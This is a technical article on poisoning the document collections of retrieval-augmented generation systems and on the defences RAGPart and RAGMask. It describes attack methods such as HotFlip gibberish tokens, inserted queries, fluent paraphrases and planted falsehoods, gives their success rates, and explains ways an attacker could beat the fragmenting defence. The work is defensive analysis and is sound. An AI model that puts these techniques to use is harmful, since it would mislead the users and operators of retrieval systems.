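# Partitioning and masking defences against poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

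## How poisoned documents get into a system's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection and uses them as context to answer a question. Without RAG, a model has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and has gaps, and models tend to make things up where they have gaps. With RAG, the operator can add a document instead of retraining the model. Web search assistants, customer-support bots and research tools in law, medicine and finance use this method.

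An attacker can also exploit the collection, because its documents often come from sources that many people can write to, such as Wikipedia, the open web, product listings or a company's shared files. Corpus poisoning means planting or editing documents in the collection so that the system retrieves them and gives a different answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the language model.

### One query, start to finish

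Most current systems search with a dense retriever, a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding). Training pushes texts about the same thing towards similar vectors. The operator runs the whole collection through the retriever in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. After that, every query goes through the same steps:

1. The retriever turns the query into an embedding.
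2. The system computes a similarity score between that embedding and the stored ones.
3. It takes the p highest-scoring passages, the top-p. (Many researchers write top-k; 5 is a common setting.)
4. It puts those passages into a prompt along with the query, and the language model writes the answer.

Many deployed systems add a reranker before the last step. This slower model processes the query together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats reranking as part of the normal production set-up and criticises research on attacks for mostly leaving it out.

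The similarity score is usually a dot product or a cosine. The dot product of a query embedding q and a document embedding d is q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …, and the cosine is that sum divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose a shopper asks which kettle is quietest, and suppose embeddings had two dimensions instead of hundreds. The query gets the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the collection holds three documents:

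| Document | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review comparing the noise of kettles | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| An article on descaling kettles | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A listing for a camping stove, with odd words added by the seller | (0.0, 1.5) | 1.20 | 0.80 |

With p = 1, a system that uses the dot product gives the language model the camping stove document, and a system that uses the cosine gives it the review. The dot product scales with vector length, and the stove document's embedding has length 1.5 while the others have length 1. With p = 2, both systems include the stove document.

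### The two conditions

A poisoned document that gets into the prompt does not necessarily change the answer, but early work on corpus poisoning studied only retrieval. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes tuning 50 passages on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question set with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. When the same 50 were planted in an unrelated finance collection, the retriever Contriever returned at least one of them in the top 20 results for 94% of the questions there. Contriever was the easiest target. Against another retriever, DPR, 50 passages reached only 19% of NQ questions, but with 500 passages, every dense retriever in the main comparison failed on at least half. Keyword search (BM25) was unaffected.

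Those passages were mostly gibberish. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of attack against a complete RAG system. The gibberish took 99% of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. They concluded that a poisoned document must rank in the top-p for the query (the retrieval condition) and must lead the language model to give the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt (the generation condition). They tested the generation condition by giving the model the poisoned text alone, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other documents.

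Their own attack, also called PoisonedRAG, builds each text from two parts, one for each condition. In the basic version the parts are the question itself and a short false statement. They planted five texts per question in the NQ collection, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model and p = 5, and also tried each part separately:

| Planted text | Poisoned share of the top five | Attacker's answer given |
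|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% |

On another question set, HotpotQA, the false statement alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A text that discusses the subject of a question is already similar to the question, so it may be retrieved without any help. This kind of poison gives a retrieval-stage defence the least to act on.

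The often-quoted 97% success rate is too high as a general estimate. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on NQ with GPT-4o-mini. Poisoned texts still filled 96% of the retrieved places, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 62% of questions. When they added a moderate number of correct texts to the collection, the poison's retrieval score fell to 48% and its success rate to 11%. With a large number, these fell to 19% and 3%. The correct passages displace some of the poison and contradict the rest. Most queries in the original NQ collection bring up only one correct passage, so an operator whose collection states each fact once is more exposed. Other attacks held up better. A variant of CorruptRAG still succeeded on half the questions in the moderately enlarged collection. Kumar and Sahaym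 (2026) point out in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that some later attacks need only one planted passage per question.

### What the poison looks like

Some poisoned texts contain strings of unrelated tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker with a copy of the retriever can find strings that score well, usually with HotFlip, a method that uses the retriever's gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect the similarity score. One passage that Zhong and colleagues tuned on basketball questions includes "russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk". Such passages tend to have embeddings of very large magnitude. When Zhong and colleagues capped the magnitude of all embeddings, the share of NQ queries that retrieved a poisoned passage fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%.

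Gibberish is also usually easy to spot by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, report a perplexity of 143 for unpoisoned documents, 989 after an attacker inserted HotFlip tokens aimed at the retriever Contriever, and 1,827 when the attacker scattered the tokens through the document. HotFlip documents aimed at another retriever, Multilingual E5, had a perplexity of 113, lower than that of the clean documents, so a perplexity filter would let them through.

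Other poisoned texts contain the query itself. A PoisonedRAG text about the iPhone SE opens by asking when the phone came out, then gives a false date in good English. The attacker needs to know nothing about the retriever, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. Kumar and Sahaym found that the released PoisonedRAG code puts the target question at the start of every passage it plants. The question makes the poison effective, but it is also very easy for a filter to find. Perplexity does not help detect these texts, since documents with the query added scored 119 in tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues.

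The hardest poisoned texts to recognise are fluent paraphrases. For their AdvRAGgen attack, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a language model to reword an off-topic document so that its embedding moves closer to the query's, while keeping the document's original message and avoiding the query's wording. The output had a perplexity of 74, about half that of the clean documents. On NQ, the attack got a poisoned document retrieved for 70% to 91% of queries, depending on the retriever. The range for HotFlip was 10% to 87%, but the low end partly reflects how briefly they ran HotFlip's search. With more than three times as many iterations, its rate against Multilingual E5 rose from 16% to 90% in a smaller test. Paraphrases made with Contriever also worked against the other three retrievers, whereas Zhong and colleagues saw almost no transfer of gibberish from one retriever to another.

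### What the attacker controls and knows

The standard assumption is that the attacker can only add or edit a small number of documents, and cannot change the retriever, the language model or the users' queries. Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot read the collection or try out questions on the language model. For a collection built from Wikipedia, they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of the documents, which is far more than such an attack needs.

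Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the retriever. A black-box attacker has no access to it, while a white-box attacker has its parameters. White-box access is a plausible assumption because many operators use retrievers that anyone can download, and a defence is weak if it depends on the attacker not knowing which one is in use. Most attacks also assume that the attacker knows the target question, at least roughly. Zhang and colleagues list some exceptions, which work on any query that contains a chosen trigger word.

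Attacks also differ in whether the attacker starts with an existing document. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attacker who has a document that the retriever would not normally return, such as a merchant who wants a product to appear under unrelated searches, or someone who wants lawyers to find a document containing an incorrect judgment. This attacker adds the poison to that document. The PoisonedRAG attacker instead writes a new document that gives a false answer to the question, so the whole document is the poison.

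### Counting successes

Three rates recur in the experiments, all of them shares of queries:

- The success rate (SR) is the share of queries for which the top-p includes at least one golden document, meaning a document that the test set marks as relevant to the query.
- The retrieval attack success rate is the share of attacked queries for which the top-p includes at least one poisoned document.
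- The answer attack success rate is the share of attacked queries for which the final answer is the one the attacker wanted.

The clean cost of a defence is the drop in SR, or in answer accuracy, when the operator switches the defence on with no attack under way. The same query can count towards both SR and the retrieval attack success rate, as it does in the kettle example with p = 2 and the dot product.

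Researchers use "ASR" for either of the attack rates, so ASR figures from different papers may measure different things. Pathmanathan and colleagues use it for retrieval, while Zou and colleagues use it for answers. The value of p also matters, because a poisoned document is more likely to reach the top 20 than the top 5. Answer rates also depend on how the answers are marked. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. They therefore counted an output in which GPT-4 named the wrong composer for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one. When they checked the GPT-4 answers by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

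An attack on a single question can succeed by the retrieval measure but fail by the answer measure. Zou and colleagues planted a text that credited John Newton with the song "What Child Is This?" and then asked who wrote it. The system retrieved the planted text, but it also retrieved a genuine passage saying that William Chatterton Dix wrote the lyrics in 1865, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

How often the model gives the attacker's answer depends on how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Zou and colleagues tested this on NQ by varying the number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved. One poisoned passage produced the attacker's answer for 48% of questions, two for 76%, three for 84%, four for 90% and five for all of them. A defence that cut the poisoned passages from five to one would therefore roughly halve the share of questions that get the attacker's answer, but the retrieval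 attack success rate would not change.

### Where a defence can act

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, sort defences by their place in the pipeline. This matters when choosing a defence because its place determines what information it can use and who bears the burden.

At indexing, the operator can screen documents or change how the system represents them. This is done once per document, before the query is known. After retrieval, the system has the query and a short list of candidates, so it can test each candidate, for instance by masking part of the text and measuring how far the similarity score drops. This requires extra retriever runs for every query, though retrievers are usually much smaller than the language models that write the answers. During generation, the system can limit how much any one passage influences the answer. RobustRAG, for example,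 has the language model answer from individual passages and then combines the answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues, who propose a rival approach, object that this assumes each golden document is sufficient by itself and requires several language-model calls per query. It does require the extra calls. The system can also trace a bad answer back to its source, but only after the user has received the answer.

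Several of these defences cut something up, and they are easy to confuse with each other and with ordinary chunking. Most production systems already divide long documents into chunks, because a whole document may not fit in the prompt and a short passage is easier to match. Each chunk is then ranked separately for a place in the top-p. Chunking can hamper an attacker by accident. Nie and colleagues report that with a chunk size of 128, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the query. The original PoisonedRAG texts were about 30 words plus the question, which ought to fit inside one chunk if that size is in tokens, so the result is probably more relevant to longer poisoned documents. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed with chunking in mind kept 81%.

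A fragmenting defence splits each document into N parts, scores sets of k parts together (each set is a mix), and uses the combined results to decide whether the whole document belongs in the top-p. It targets the retrieval condition, aiming to stop a few poisoned fragments from getting the rest of the document into the prompt. A separation defence keeps retrieved passages intact but apart from one another, so that one bad passage cannot determine the answer. It targets the generation condition and assumes that some poison has already been retrieved. Fragmenting does little against a document that is false and on topic throughout. Separation fails when most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, as they were on NQ, where the five PoisonedRAG texts filled nearly every place in the top five.

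## Checking whether the threat is one that retrieval can stop

Fragmenting and masking work by weakening the text that lifts a document's ranking, so they only help if the document would rank low without that text. The camping stove listing in the kettle example would drop out of the results without the seller's odd words. But suppose the maker of a noisy kettle publishes a page saying that its kettle was the quietest in independent tests. The page ranks well because it is about the right subject, and it has no added text to weaken.

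The stove listing is a boosted irrelevant document, and the kettle page is a relevant falsehood. Anyone choosing a defence should first work out which poses the greater threat, because a defence that removes nearly all boosted documents can leave relevant falsehoods in place.

### Mount Everest in Spain

Pathmanathan and colleagues, who designed the fragmenting defence RAGPart and the masking defence RAGMask, concede that both may miss falsehoods that are relevant to the query. In their example, a user asks where Mount Everest is. A genuine document says it lies between Nepal and Tibet, and a poisoned one says it is in Spain. Both are about Everest's location, so the retriever embeds both close to the query. The poisoned document's fragments are as much about Everest as the genuine one's, and masking a few words should lower the two documents' similarity scores by similar amounts.

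They argue that a retriever which returns the false document doesn't encode the fact that would show the document is false, so nothing at the retrieval stage can stop this kind of poison. They leave it to generation-stage defences, or to a better retriever trained on hard negatives, which are wrong passages that a retriever tends to return for a query.

Independent measurements support what they say about retrievers. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested retrievers on a benchmark in which each item has an opening text and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small factual error. In one item, the true continuation mentions a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one mentions a "Wireless Bill". Retrievers typically chose the true continuation 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models those retrievers were built from chose it 60% to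 70% of the time, counting the continuation with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

Wu and colleagues then added 996 continuations from other items, so that the best retriever had to choose from a thousand candidates instead of four. Its accuracy fell from 33% to 27%, which they present as a further weakness. The result also shows that the retriever is good at matching topic, because in about four out of five cases where it had picked the true continuation from the original four, it still ranked that continuation above all 996 additions.

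The exact percentages may not carry over to real queries, because retrievers aren't designed to pick continuations. But *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a similar result for whole documents. In its example, notes on the cancer drug Erlotinib differ only in year, trial phase and measured potency, and their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.97. On a benchmark of 40 near-identical documents in groups of four, retrieval picked the right document from the group 20% of the time.

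A second relevance check doesn't solve the problem either. Zou and colleagues attacked CRAG, a RAG system that adds a small model to judge whether the retrieved passages are relevant. The poisoned passages were relevant, so the attack still produced the intended answer for 78% of NQ questions, compared with 97% for the basic system.

### Whether training or agreement can help

Tran and colleagues cite work in which carefully chosen hard negatives made retrievers more robust to attack. The gap that Wu and colleagues found between retrievers and their original language models suggests that there is some factual knowledge to recover. But a retriever can only learn facts that exist when it is trained, so it could learn that Everest isn't in Spain but not that a company changed its refund period last week. Retraining it for every such change would give up the main convenience of RAG. Hard negatives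 look most promising for stable, well-known facts, which the language model is also most likely to get right without any documents.

A system can also use information about where a document came from, so the claim that nothing at the retrieval stage can work is a little too strong. RAGRank, one of the defences that Tran and colleagues describe, adds the authority of the source to the retrieval score. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses credibility scores from 0 to 10, which a model assigns in one test setting and which are fixed in the other at 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for every planted passage. The fixed scores give a generous upper bound, since a real operator doesn't know which documents an attacker planted. Source scores also give little protection if the attacker edits a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

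The other hope is that genuine passages will contradict the false one. This is most likely to work against an attack like CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which plants only one text per query. Several correct passages could outvote that text, but if the system retrieves only one correct passage, the vote is a tie.

An attacker who can plant one document can often plant several. *ReliableRAG* tests with three different documents that all support the same wrong answer, and *Cordon-MAS* (2026) includes an adaptive attack in which the poisoned documents corroborate one another. RobustRAG looks for agreement among answers from separate passages. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it with five poisoned documents per question, and it still gave the attacker's answer to 54% of NQ questions.

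Retrieving more passages brings in more genuine ones, but this isn't a reliable defence either. Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages, p, to 50, so that about 10% were poisoned. On HotpotQA, the system still gave the attacker's answer to 41% of questions. Presumably many of the other 45 passages were on the subject but didn't state the answer, so they didn't contradict the poison.

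### The documents in the RAGPart experiment

Pathmanathan and colleagues drew 512 queries at random from their question sets, NQ and FiQA (financial questions with a collection of 57,638 documents). For each query, they picked three documents at random from the collection and treated them as malicious. Each attack then added its poison to those documents, or reworded them, to get them into the top-p.

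This choice suits the defences. Let s be the similarity between the query and a malicious document without its boost, and let t be the p-th highest score among the genuine documents. A defence that cancels the boost perfectly is sure to keep the document out only if s is lower than t. A document drawn at random from NQ's 2.7 million passages is almost certain to meet that condition. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how well RAGPart and RAGMask cancel a boost, but not of how they cope with relevant falsehoods. It also provides little evidence about the generation condition, since a random passage is unlikely to support any particular wrong answer.

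The AdvRAGgen attack is the closest to the Everest case, because it adds the subject of the query to the document. Pathmanathan and colleagues say this made the attack harder to defend against. The attack still started from the same randomly chosen documents, however.

In PoisonedRAG, s is often above t. To make a system name the wrong chief executive of OpenAI, for example, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short news item saying that Tim Cook, known for running Apple, took the job in 2024. They kept asking for new versions until the text alone produced the wrong answer, which took fewer than three attempts on average. The news item is about exactly what the user asked. In the basic attack, the only boost is the question that they put in front of it, and a defence that cancelled this boost perfectly would leave the news item where it was. Their results for the false statements alone show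 roughly what would happen then:

| Question set | Attacker's answer given, with the question in front | Attacker's answer given, false statement alone |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 97% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 91% | 57% |

Kim and colleagues admit that their token-masking defence, GMTP, may miss naturally written falsehoods. They point out that an attacker who doesn't optimise a document can't be sure that a system will retrieve it. How much protection this uncertainty gives depends heavily on the collection. The false statements alone took only 36% of the top five places on MS MARCO, but nearly all of them on HotpotQA. Operators can measure this by writing a few dozen plausible false statements about the collection's subject, adding them to a test copy without any boost, and counting how many reach the top-p. If most of them do, a defence that cancels boosts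 is the wrong one to start with.

### When boosting is the realistic threat

Boosted irrelevant documents are still a problem in the two cases that Pathmanathan and colleagues have in mind, the merchant's product listing and the incorrect legal judgment. Everything in the listing may be true, so fact-checking at the generation stage would find nothing wrong. The seller also gains as soon as the product appears, so retrieval is the natural place to stop this.

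The legal case is less clear-cut. If the judgment has nothing to do with the lawyer's query, it needs a boost to be retrieved, and a retrieval-stage defence can act on that boost. If it already concerns the query, it needs no boost, and the operator faces the same problem as in the Everest example.

Boosting doesn't take much skill. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that dense retrievers favour short documents, names that appear early or repeatedly, and exact matches with the query's wording. In one test, the query is who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The decoy document repeats the title three times and says the game received mixed reviews. The competing document names the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of a text about a town in Nigeria. In tests like this, even the best retrievers preferred the document with the answer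 less than 10% of the time.

The comparison is uneven because most of the answer document is about something else, but it still shows that a seller could boost a listing using plain English, without access to the retriever. Such documents can also do harm without containing a false answer. Fayyaz and colleagues report that documents favoured by the retriever could make a language model perform 34% worse than it did with no documents.

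### Perplexity and paraphrase filters

An operator might hope to avoid fragmenting and masking altogether by using a simpler filter. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested perplexity, as measured by the small language model GPT-2. Clean documents averaged 143, and the averages for HotFlip poison on NQ depended heavily on which retriever the attacker was targeting:

| Poison | Contriever | ANCE | GTE Large | Multilingual E5 |
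|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip tokens | 989 | 5,726 | 224 | 113 |
| HotFlip tokens, scattered | 1,827 | 12,021 | 447 | 392 |
| Query inserted | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| Fluent paraphrase (AdvRAGgen) | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

A filter that discards text with perplexity well above the clean average would catch most of the gradient-made poison but pass the inserted queries and the paraphrases. A threshold low enough to catch those would also discard a large share of the genuine documents. Flagging unusually low perplexity might catch some paraphrases, but probably also many legitimate pages that people wrote with the help of a language model. On FiQA, the perplexities were lower still, at 100 for inserted queries and 53 for paraphrases.

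Kim and colleagues found a similar split in how many poisoned documents a perplexity filter removed. It removed at least 99.6% of those made with HotFlip. In another attack, AdvDecoding, a language model proposes the added tokens and the attacker keeps those that read naturally and raise the similarity score. The filter removed only 55% of these documents on NQ, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS MARCO, though the percentages are rough because the attack used five planted documents. Filtering barely changed ranking quality on clean data. On NQ, nDCG@10, a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, fell from 0.418 to 0.417. A perplexity filter is therefore a reasonable first layer for an operator who expects documents poisoned by gradient-based attacks such as HotFlip.

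Zou and colleagues got worse results with a perplexity filter, which had to discard a large share of the clean texts to catch most PoisonedRAG texts, even the versions made with HotFlip. But the tool they name for calculating perplexity, cl100k_base, is a tokeniser (a program that splits text into tokens) and doesn't assign probabilities, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

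Perplexity doesn't help much with spotting falsehoods either. The language models that Wu and colleagues tested did fairly well because they compared true and false versions of the same statement. A filter has only one document and a fixed threshold, and one wrong word hardly changes the average for a whole passage.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried rewording every document before retrieval, using the language model Llama 3.3 70B. This worked well against both HotFlip attacks because rewording breaks up the token strings that the attacker found. It failed against inserted queries and AdvRAGgen because those attacks match the query by meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves.

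Rewording millions of documents is also expensive, so Zou and colleagues reworded the question instead. For example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become "Who holds the position of chief executive officer at OpenAI?" The basic PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 87% of the time on NQ, down from 97%, and 79% of the time on MS MARCO, down from 91%.

Rewording documents may also make legitimate ones harder to retrieve. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword true statements to resemble the query as little as possible, and a retriever then correctly answered only about 30% of the questions it had previously got right. Ordinary paraphrasing should do less damage, but an operator would need to measure how much.

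Removing duplicates takes less computation but had no effect. Zou and colleagues compared the texts' SHA-256 hashes, which in practice match only when two texts are identical, and GPT-4 had worded each poisoned text differently.

### Matching the poison to a defence

| Poison | Defences that could in principle act on it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant document with gradient-made tokens | Perplexity filter, document paraphrasing, fragmenting, masking |
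| Irrelevant document with the query inserted | Fragmenting, masking, a search for the query's exact wording |
| Irrelevant document reworded to fit the query | Fragmenting, masking |
| Relevant falsehood with a boost, as in PoisonedRAG | Fragmenting or masking for the boost, plus a defence against the falsehood itself |
| A single relevant falsehood | Agreement among passages, source credibility, training on hard negatives |
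| Several relevant falsehoods that agree | Source credibility, training on hard negatives; agreement only if more passages state the right answer |

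## Splitting each document into fragments and averaging their embeddings

The text that raises a poisoned document's retrieval score often takes up only a small part of the document, such as one sentence that repeats the query or a run of odd tokens. RAGPart, the fragmenting defence that Pathmanathan and colleagues published in December 2025, exploits this by embedding each part of a document separately and averaging the embeddings, so that each part has only a fixed share in the document's score.

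### The procedure

The operator chooses N, the number of fragments per document, and k, the number of fragments in a mix. Each document has C(N,k) = N!/(k!(N−k)!) possible mixes. Most of the published results use N = 5 and k = 3, which gives 10 mixes.

The operator does the first four steps once, at indexing:

1. Split each document into N fragments.
2. Run the retriever on each fragment separately, which gives N embeddings.
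3. Average the embeddings in every possible set of k fragments.
4. Store the averages in C(N,k) indexes, one for each set. The first index holds the average of fragments 1, 2 and 3 of every document, the second holds the average of fragments 1, 2 and 4, and so on.

The system then does two things for each query:

5. It embeds the query as usual and takes the top-p documents from each index, which gives ten lists.
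6. It counts how many lists each document appears in, and gives the language model the p documents that appear most often.

The fragments affect only the ranking, and a document that wins a place goes into the prompt whole.

Pathmanathan and colleagues do not specify how to choose where to cut a document, or what value of p they used to get their results. Their compute estimates treat a fragment as 1/N of the document, which suggests equal lengths. An operator also has to decide how to break ties in the vote, which will be common with only ten lists.

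### Why a fragment can stand in for a document

RAGPart relies on fragments having embeddings similar to that of the whole document, and the training of some retrievers encourages this. In *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained Contriever to score two random spans from the same document as more similar to each other than to spans from other documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe these pairs, not quite accurately, as a random portion matched with the full document. The actual procedure arguably suits RAGPart better, since it makes the embeddings of a document's parts more similar to one another. But two random spans often overlap, while RAGPart's fragments don't, so the training gives less reason to expect similar embeddings for the first and last fifths of a document that changes subject halfway.

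Pathmanathan and colleagues report the same tendency in retrievers trained in other ways, but it is only a tendency, since splitting lowered SR for all four retrievers they tested.

### The arithmetic of dilution

With plain dot products, the score of a mix is the average of its fragments' scores:

q · (a + b + c)/3 = (q · a + q · b + q · c)/3

Suppose N = 5 and k = 3, and a mix needs a score of 0.55 to get into the top-p of its index. A malicious document is unrelated to the query, so its fragments score 0.30, but the attacker has boosted one of them to 0.90. A mix that contains the boosted fragment scores (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3 = 0.50, which isn't enough. If the attacker boosts two fragments, three of the ten mixes contain both, and those mixes score 0.70 and get in.

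| Document | Scores of its five fragments | Scores of its ten mixes | Lists it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, one fragment boosted | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | six at 0.50, four at 0.30 | 0 |
| Malicious, two boosted | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | three at 0.70, six at 0.50, one at 0.30 | 3 |
| Malicious, three boosted | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 | one at 0.90, six at 0.70, three at 0.50 | 7 |
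| Golden, answer in one fragment, rest off the subject | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | six at 0.50, four at 0.30 | 0 |
| Golden, answer in one fragment, rest on the subject | 0.90, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | six at 0.63, four at 0.50 | 6 |

The first and fourth rows contain the same numbers, so the defence can't distinguish a golden document with one relevant paragraph from a malicious document with one boosted paragraph, and it retrieves neither. RAGPart works for documents that are relevant throughout. If a shopper wants the quietest kettle, a page about kettle noise would still be retrieved, but a long buying guide with a single paragraph on noise might not be.

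Research on ordinary search also suggests that averaging hurts retrieval when only a few passages in a document are relevant. *DAPFAM* (2025), a benchmark for patent search, compares four ways to combine the scores of a patent's passages into one score: the maximum, the average of the best three, the average of all of them, and the sum. For dense retrieval, the best configurations all used the maximum or the average of the best three. The patents average about 11,000 tokens, so most of their passages have little to do with the query. Averaging should do less harm with short encyclopedia passages, but a fifth of a 100-word passage is only 20 words, and a fragment that begins "He won it again in 1987" contains little information for retrieval.

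The maximum would be a very poor choice for security, because a single boosted fragment would decide the score. The average is more robust but less sensitive, and choosing k is one way to balance the two properties.

### Long vectors and cosine scores

To get past the defence with one fragment, an attacker must raise that fragment's score above kt − (k−1)b, where k is the number of fragments, t is the entry score and b is the score of each other fragment. In the example, this threshold is 3 × 0.55 − 2 × 0.30 = 1.05, so the attacker must raise the fragment's score from 0.90 to just above 1.05 for the document to enter six of the ten lists. With k = 5, the fragment would need to score more than 1.55.

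A fragment with an unusually long embedding could reach such a dot product. Pathmanathan and colleagues reply that long embeddings are hard to craft and that an operator could detect them as anomalies. The second claim is better supported than the first. Zhong and colleagues found that their tuned passages had very long embeddings, and they argue that an attacker who targets many queries at once should aim for length, because no single direction is close to all the queries. An operator who uses RAGPart with dot products could cap the length of each fragment's embedding before averaging, as Zhong and colleagues did with whole passages to stop their own attack.

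Using cosine similarity removes the advantage of longer embedding vectors, but it can also reduce accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues in effect switched Contriever from dot product to cosine, its accuracy on ordinary NQ queries fell from 56.7% to 49.8%.

The cosine also changes the dilution arithmetic. The average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, and the cosine divides by that length. Suppose that each fragment's embedding has length 1, that the boosted fragment has a similarity of 0.3 to the other two in its mix, and that those two have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. Their average then has a length of about 0.79, and the mix scores 0.50/0.79 = 0.63 instead of 0.50. Genuine documents gain too, so the entry score also rises. But a document with a foreign sentence pasted into it gains more than one whose fragments resemble one another.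 Anyone who uses a cosine-based retriever should test the defence with cosine scores before relying on the dot-product reasoning.

### Where the voting comes from

RAGPart builds on defences for classifiers that came with proofs. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) is designed to protect an image classifier whose training data might contain poison. It assigns each training image to one of many partitions, using only the content of that image, and trains a separate classifier on each partition. The classifiers then vote. An attacker who adds or removes an image changes only one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class has 31 votes and the runner-up has 20, an attacker who changes five votes can at most narrow the lead to 26 to 25. The method could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST,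 a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

The sets of k out of N come from work on groups of cooperating software agents. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that receives messages from several others, where an attacker controls fewer than half of the messages. The agent computes an action from each subset of k messages, then takes the majority choice, or the median if the action is a number. They count a subset as bad if it contains even one bad message, so they prefer a small k. With nine messages, two of them bad, 21 of the 36 pairs are clean, but only 35 of the 84 triples are.

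Applying this recipe directly to documents gives what Pathmanathan and colleagues call the naive combination of fragments. The operator picks k fragments, joins them as text, and embeds the result. RAGPart instead embeds each fragment separately and then averages the embeddings. A retriever doesn't weight all the words in a text equally, and an attacker chooses poison that dominates the embedding of the text around it, so the poison is likely to dominate the embedding of the joined text too. When RAGPart averages three embeddings, the poisoned fragment's weight is always one third.

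### The conditions for robustness

Pathmanathan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for each method. They assume that without an attack, all the lists contain the same p documents. If one malicious document enters x of the C(N,k) lists and pushes out the same genuine document each time, the genuine document is still in the other C(N,k) − x lists. It therefore wins the vote if x is less than half of C(N,k).

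The next step is to count x. Let f be the number of poisoned fragments in the malicious document. For joined text, one poisoned fragment is enough to make a mix count as poisoned, so the condition is

C(N,k) − C(N−f,k) < ½ C(N,k).

For RAGPart, they suppose that averaging makes a single poisoned fragment harmless, so that a mix counts as poisoned only if it contains at least two. The condition becomes

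C(N,k) − C(N−f,k) − f·C(N−f,k−1) < ½ C(N,k).

With N = 5 and k = 3, x has to be below 5:

| Poisoned fragments | Poisoned mixes, joined text | Poisoned mixes, RAGPart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (fails) | 0 (holds) |
| 2 | 9 (fails) | 3 (holds) |
| 3 | 10 (fails) | 7 (fails) |

With k = 3, joined text needs at least 11 fragments to withstand two poisoned ones. RAGPart needs at least seven fragments to withstand three poisoned ones.

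The condition is stricter when there are several malicious documents, because together they can push the same genuine document out of many lists. With *a* malicious documents, the poisoned share of each one's mixes must be below 1/(*a*+1). When each has two poisoned fragments, that share is k(k−1)/(N(N−1)), or 30% for N = 5 and k = 3. This is below the limit for two malicious documents (33%) but above the limit for three (25%), the number used per query in the experiments.

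An attacker can exploit this by putting the poison in different places. Suppose the first malicious document has poison in fragments 1 and 2, the second in fragments 3 and 4, and the third in fragments 1 and 5. Each enters three of the ten lists, and together they enter eight. The lowest-ranked genuine document remains in only two lists, so one of the malicious documents takes its place.

PoisonedRAG-style attacks commonly plant five documents per question, for which the limit is 17%. By the formula, N = 7 with k = 3 would be enough, since the poisoned share falls to 14%. This assumes the poison still fits into two fragments when the fragments get smaller. Poison that fills 40% of the document takes up two fragments out of five or four out of ten, so with k = 3, raising N from 5 to 10 increases the poisoned share from 30% to 33%. A larger N helps only against poison that is short compared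 with a fragment.

### Why the conditions are not a certificate

A certificate guarantees a result whatever the attacker does, within a stated limit. Levine and Feizi's method has one because a poisoned image can affect only one voter. Sharing material between voters does not by itself rule out a certificate, and RAGPart's difficulties have other causes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends Levine and Feizi's method so that each training example feeds several classifiers, and the extended method still has a proof.

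The claim that a single poisoned fragment is harmless is based on typical scores, not a proof, and a fragment that scored 1.10 in the example above would disprove it. Under the strict count that Sun and colleagues use, two poisoned fragments make nine of the ten mixes suspect, so only a document that appeared in all ten lists would be safe from the attacker.

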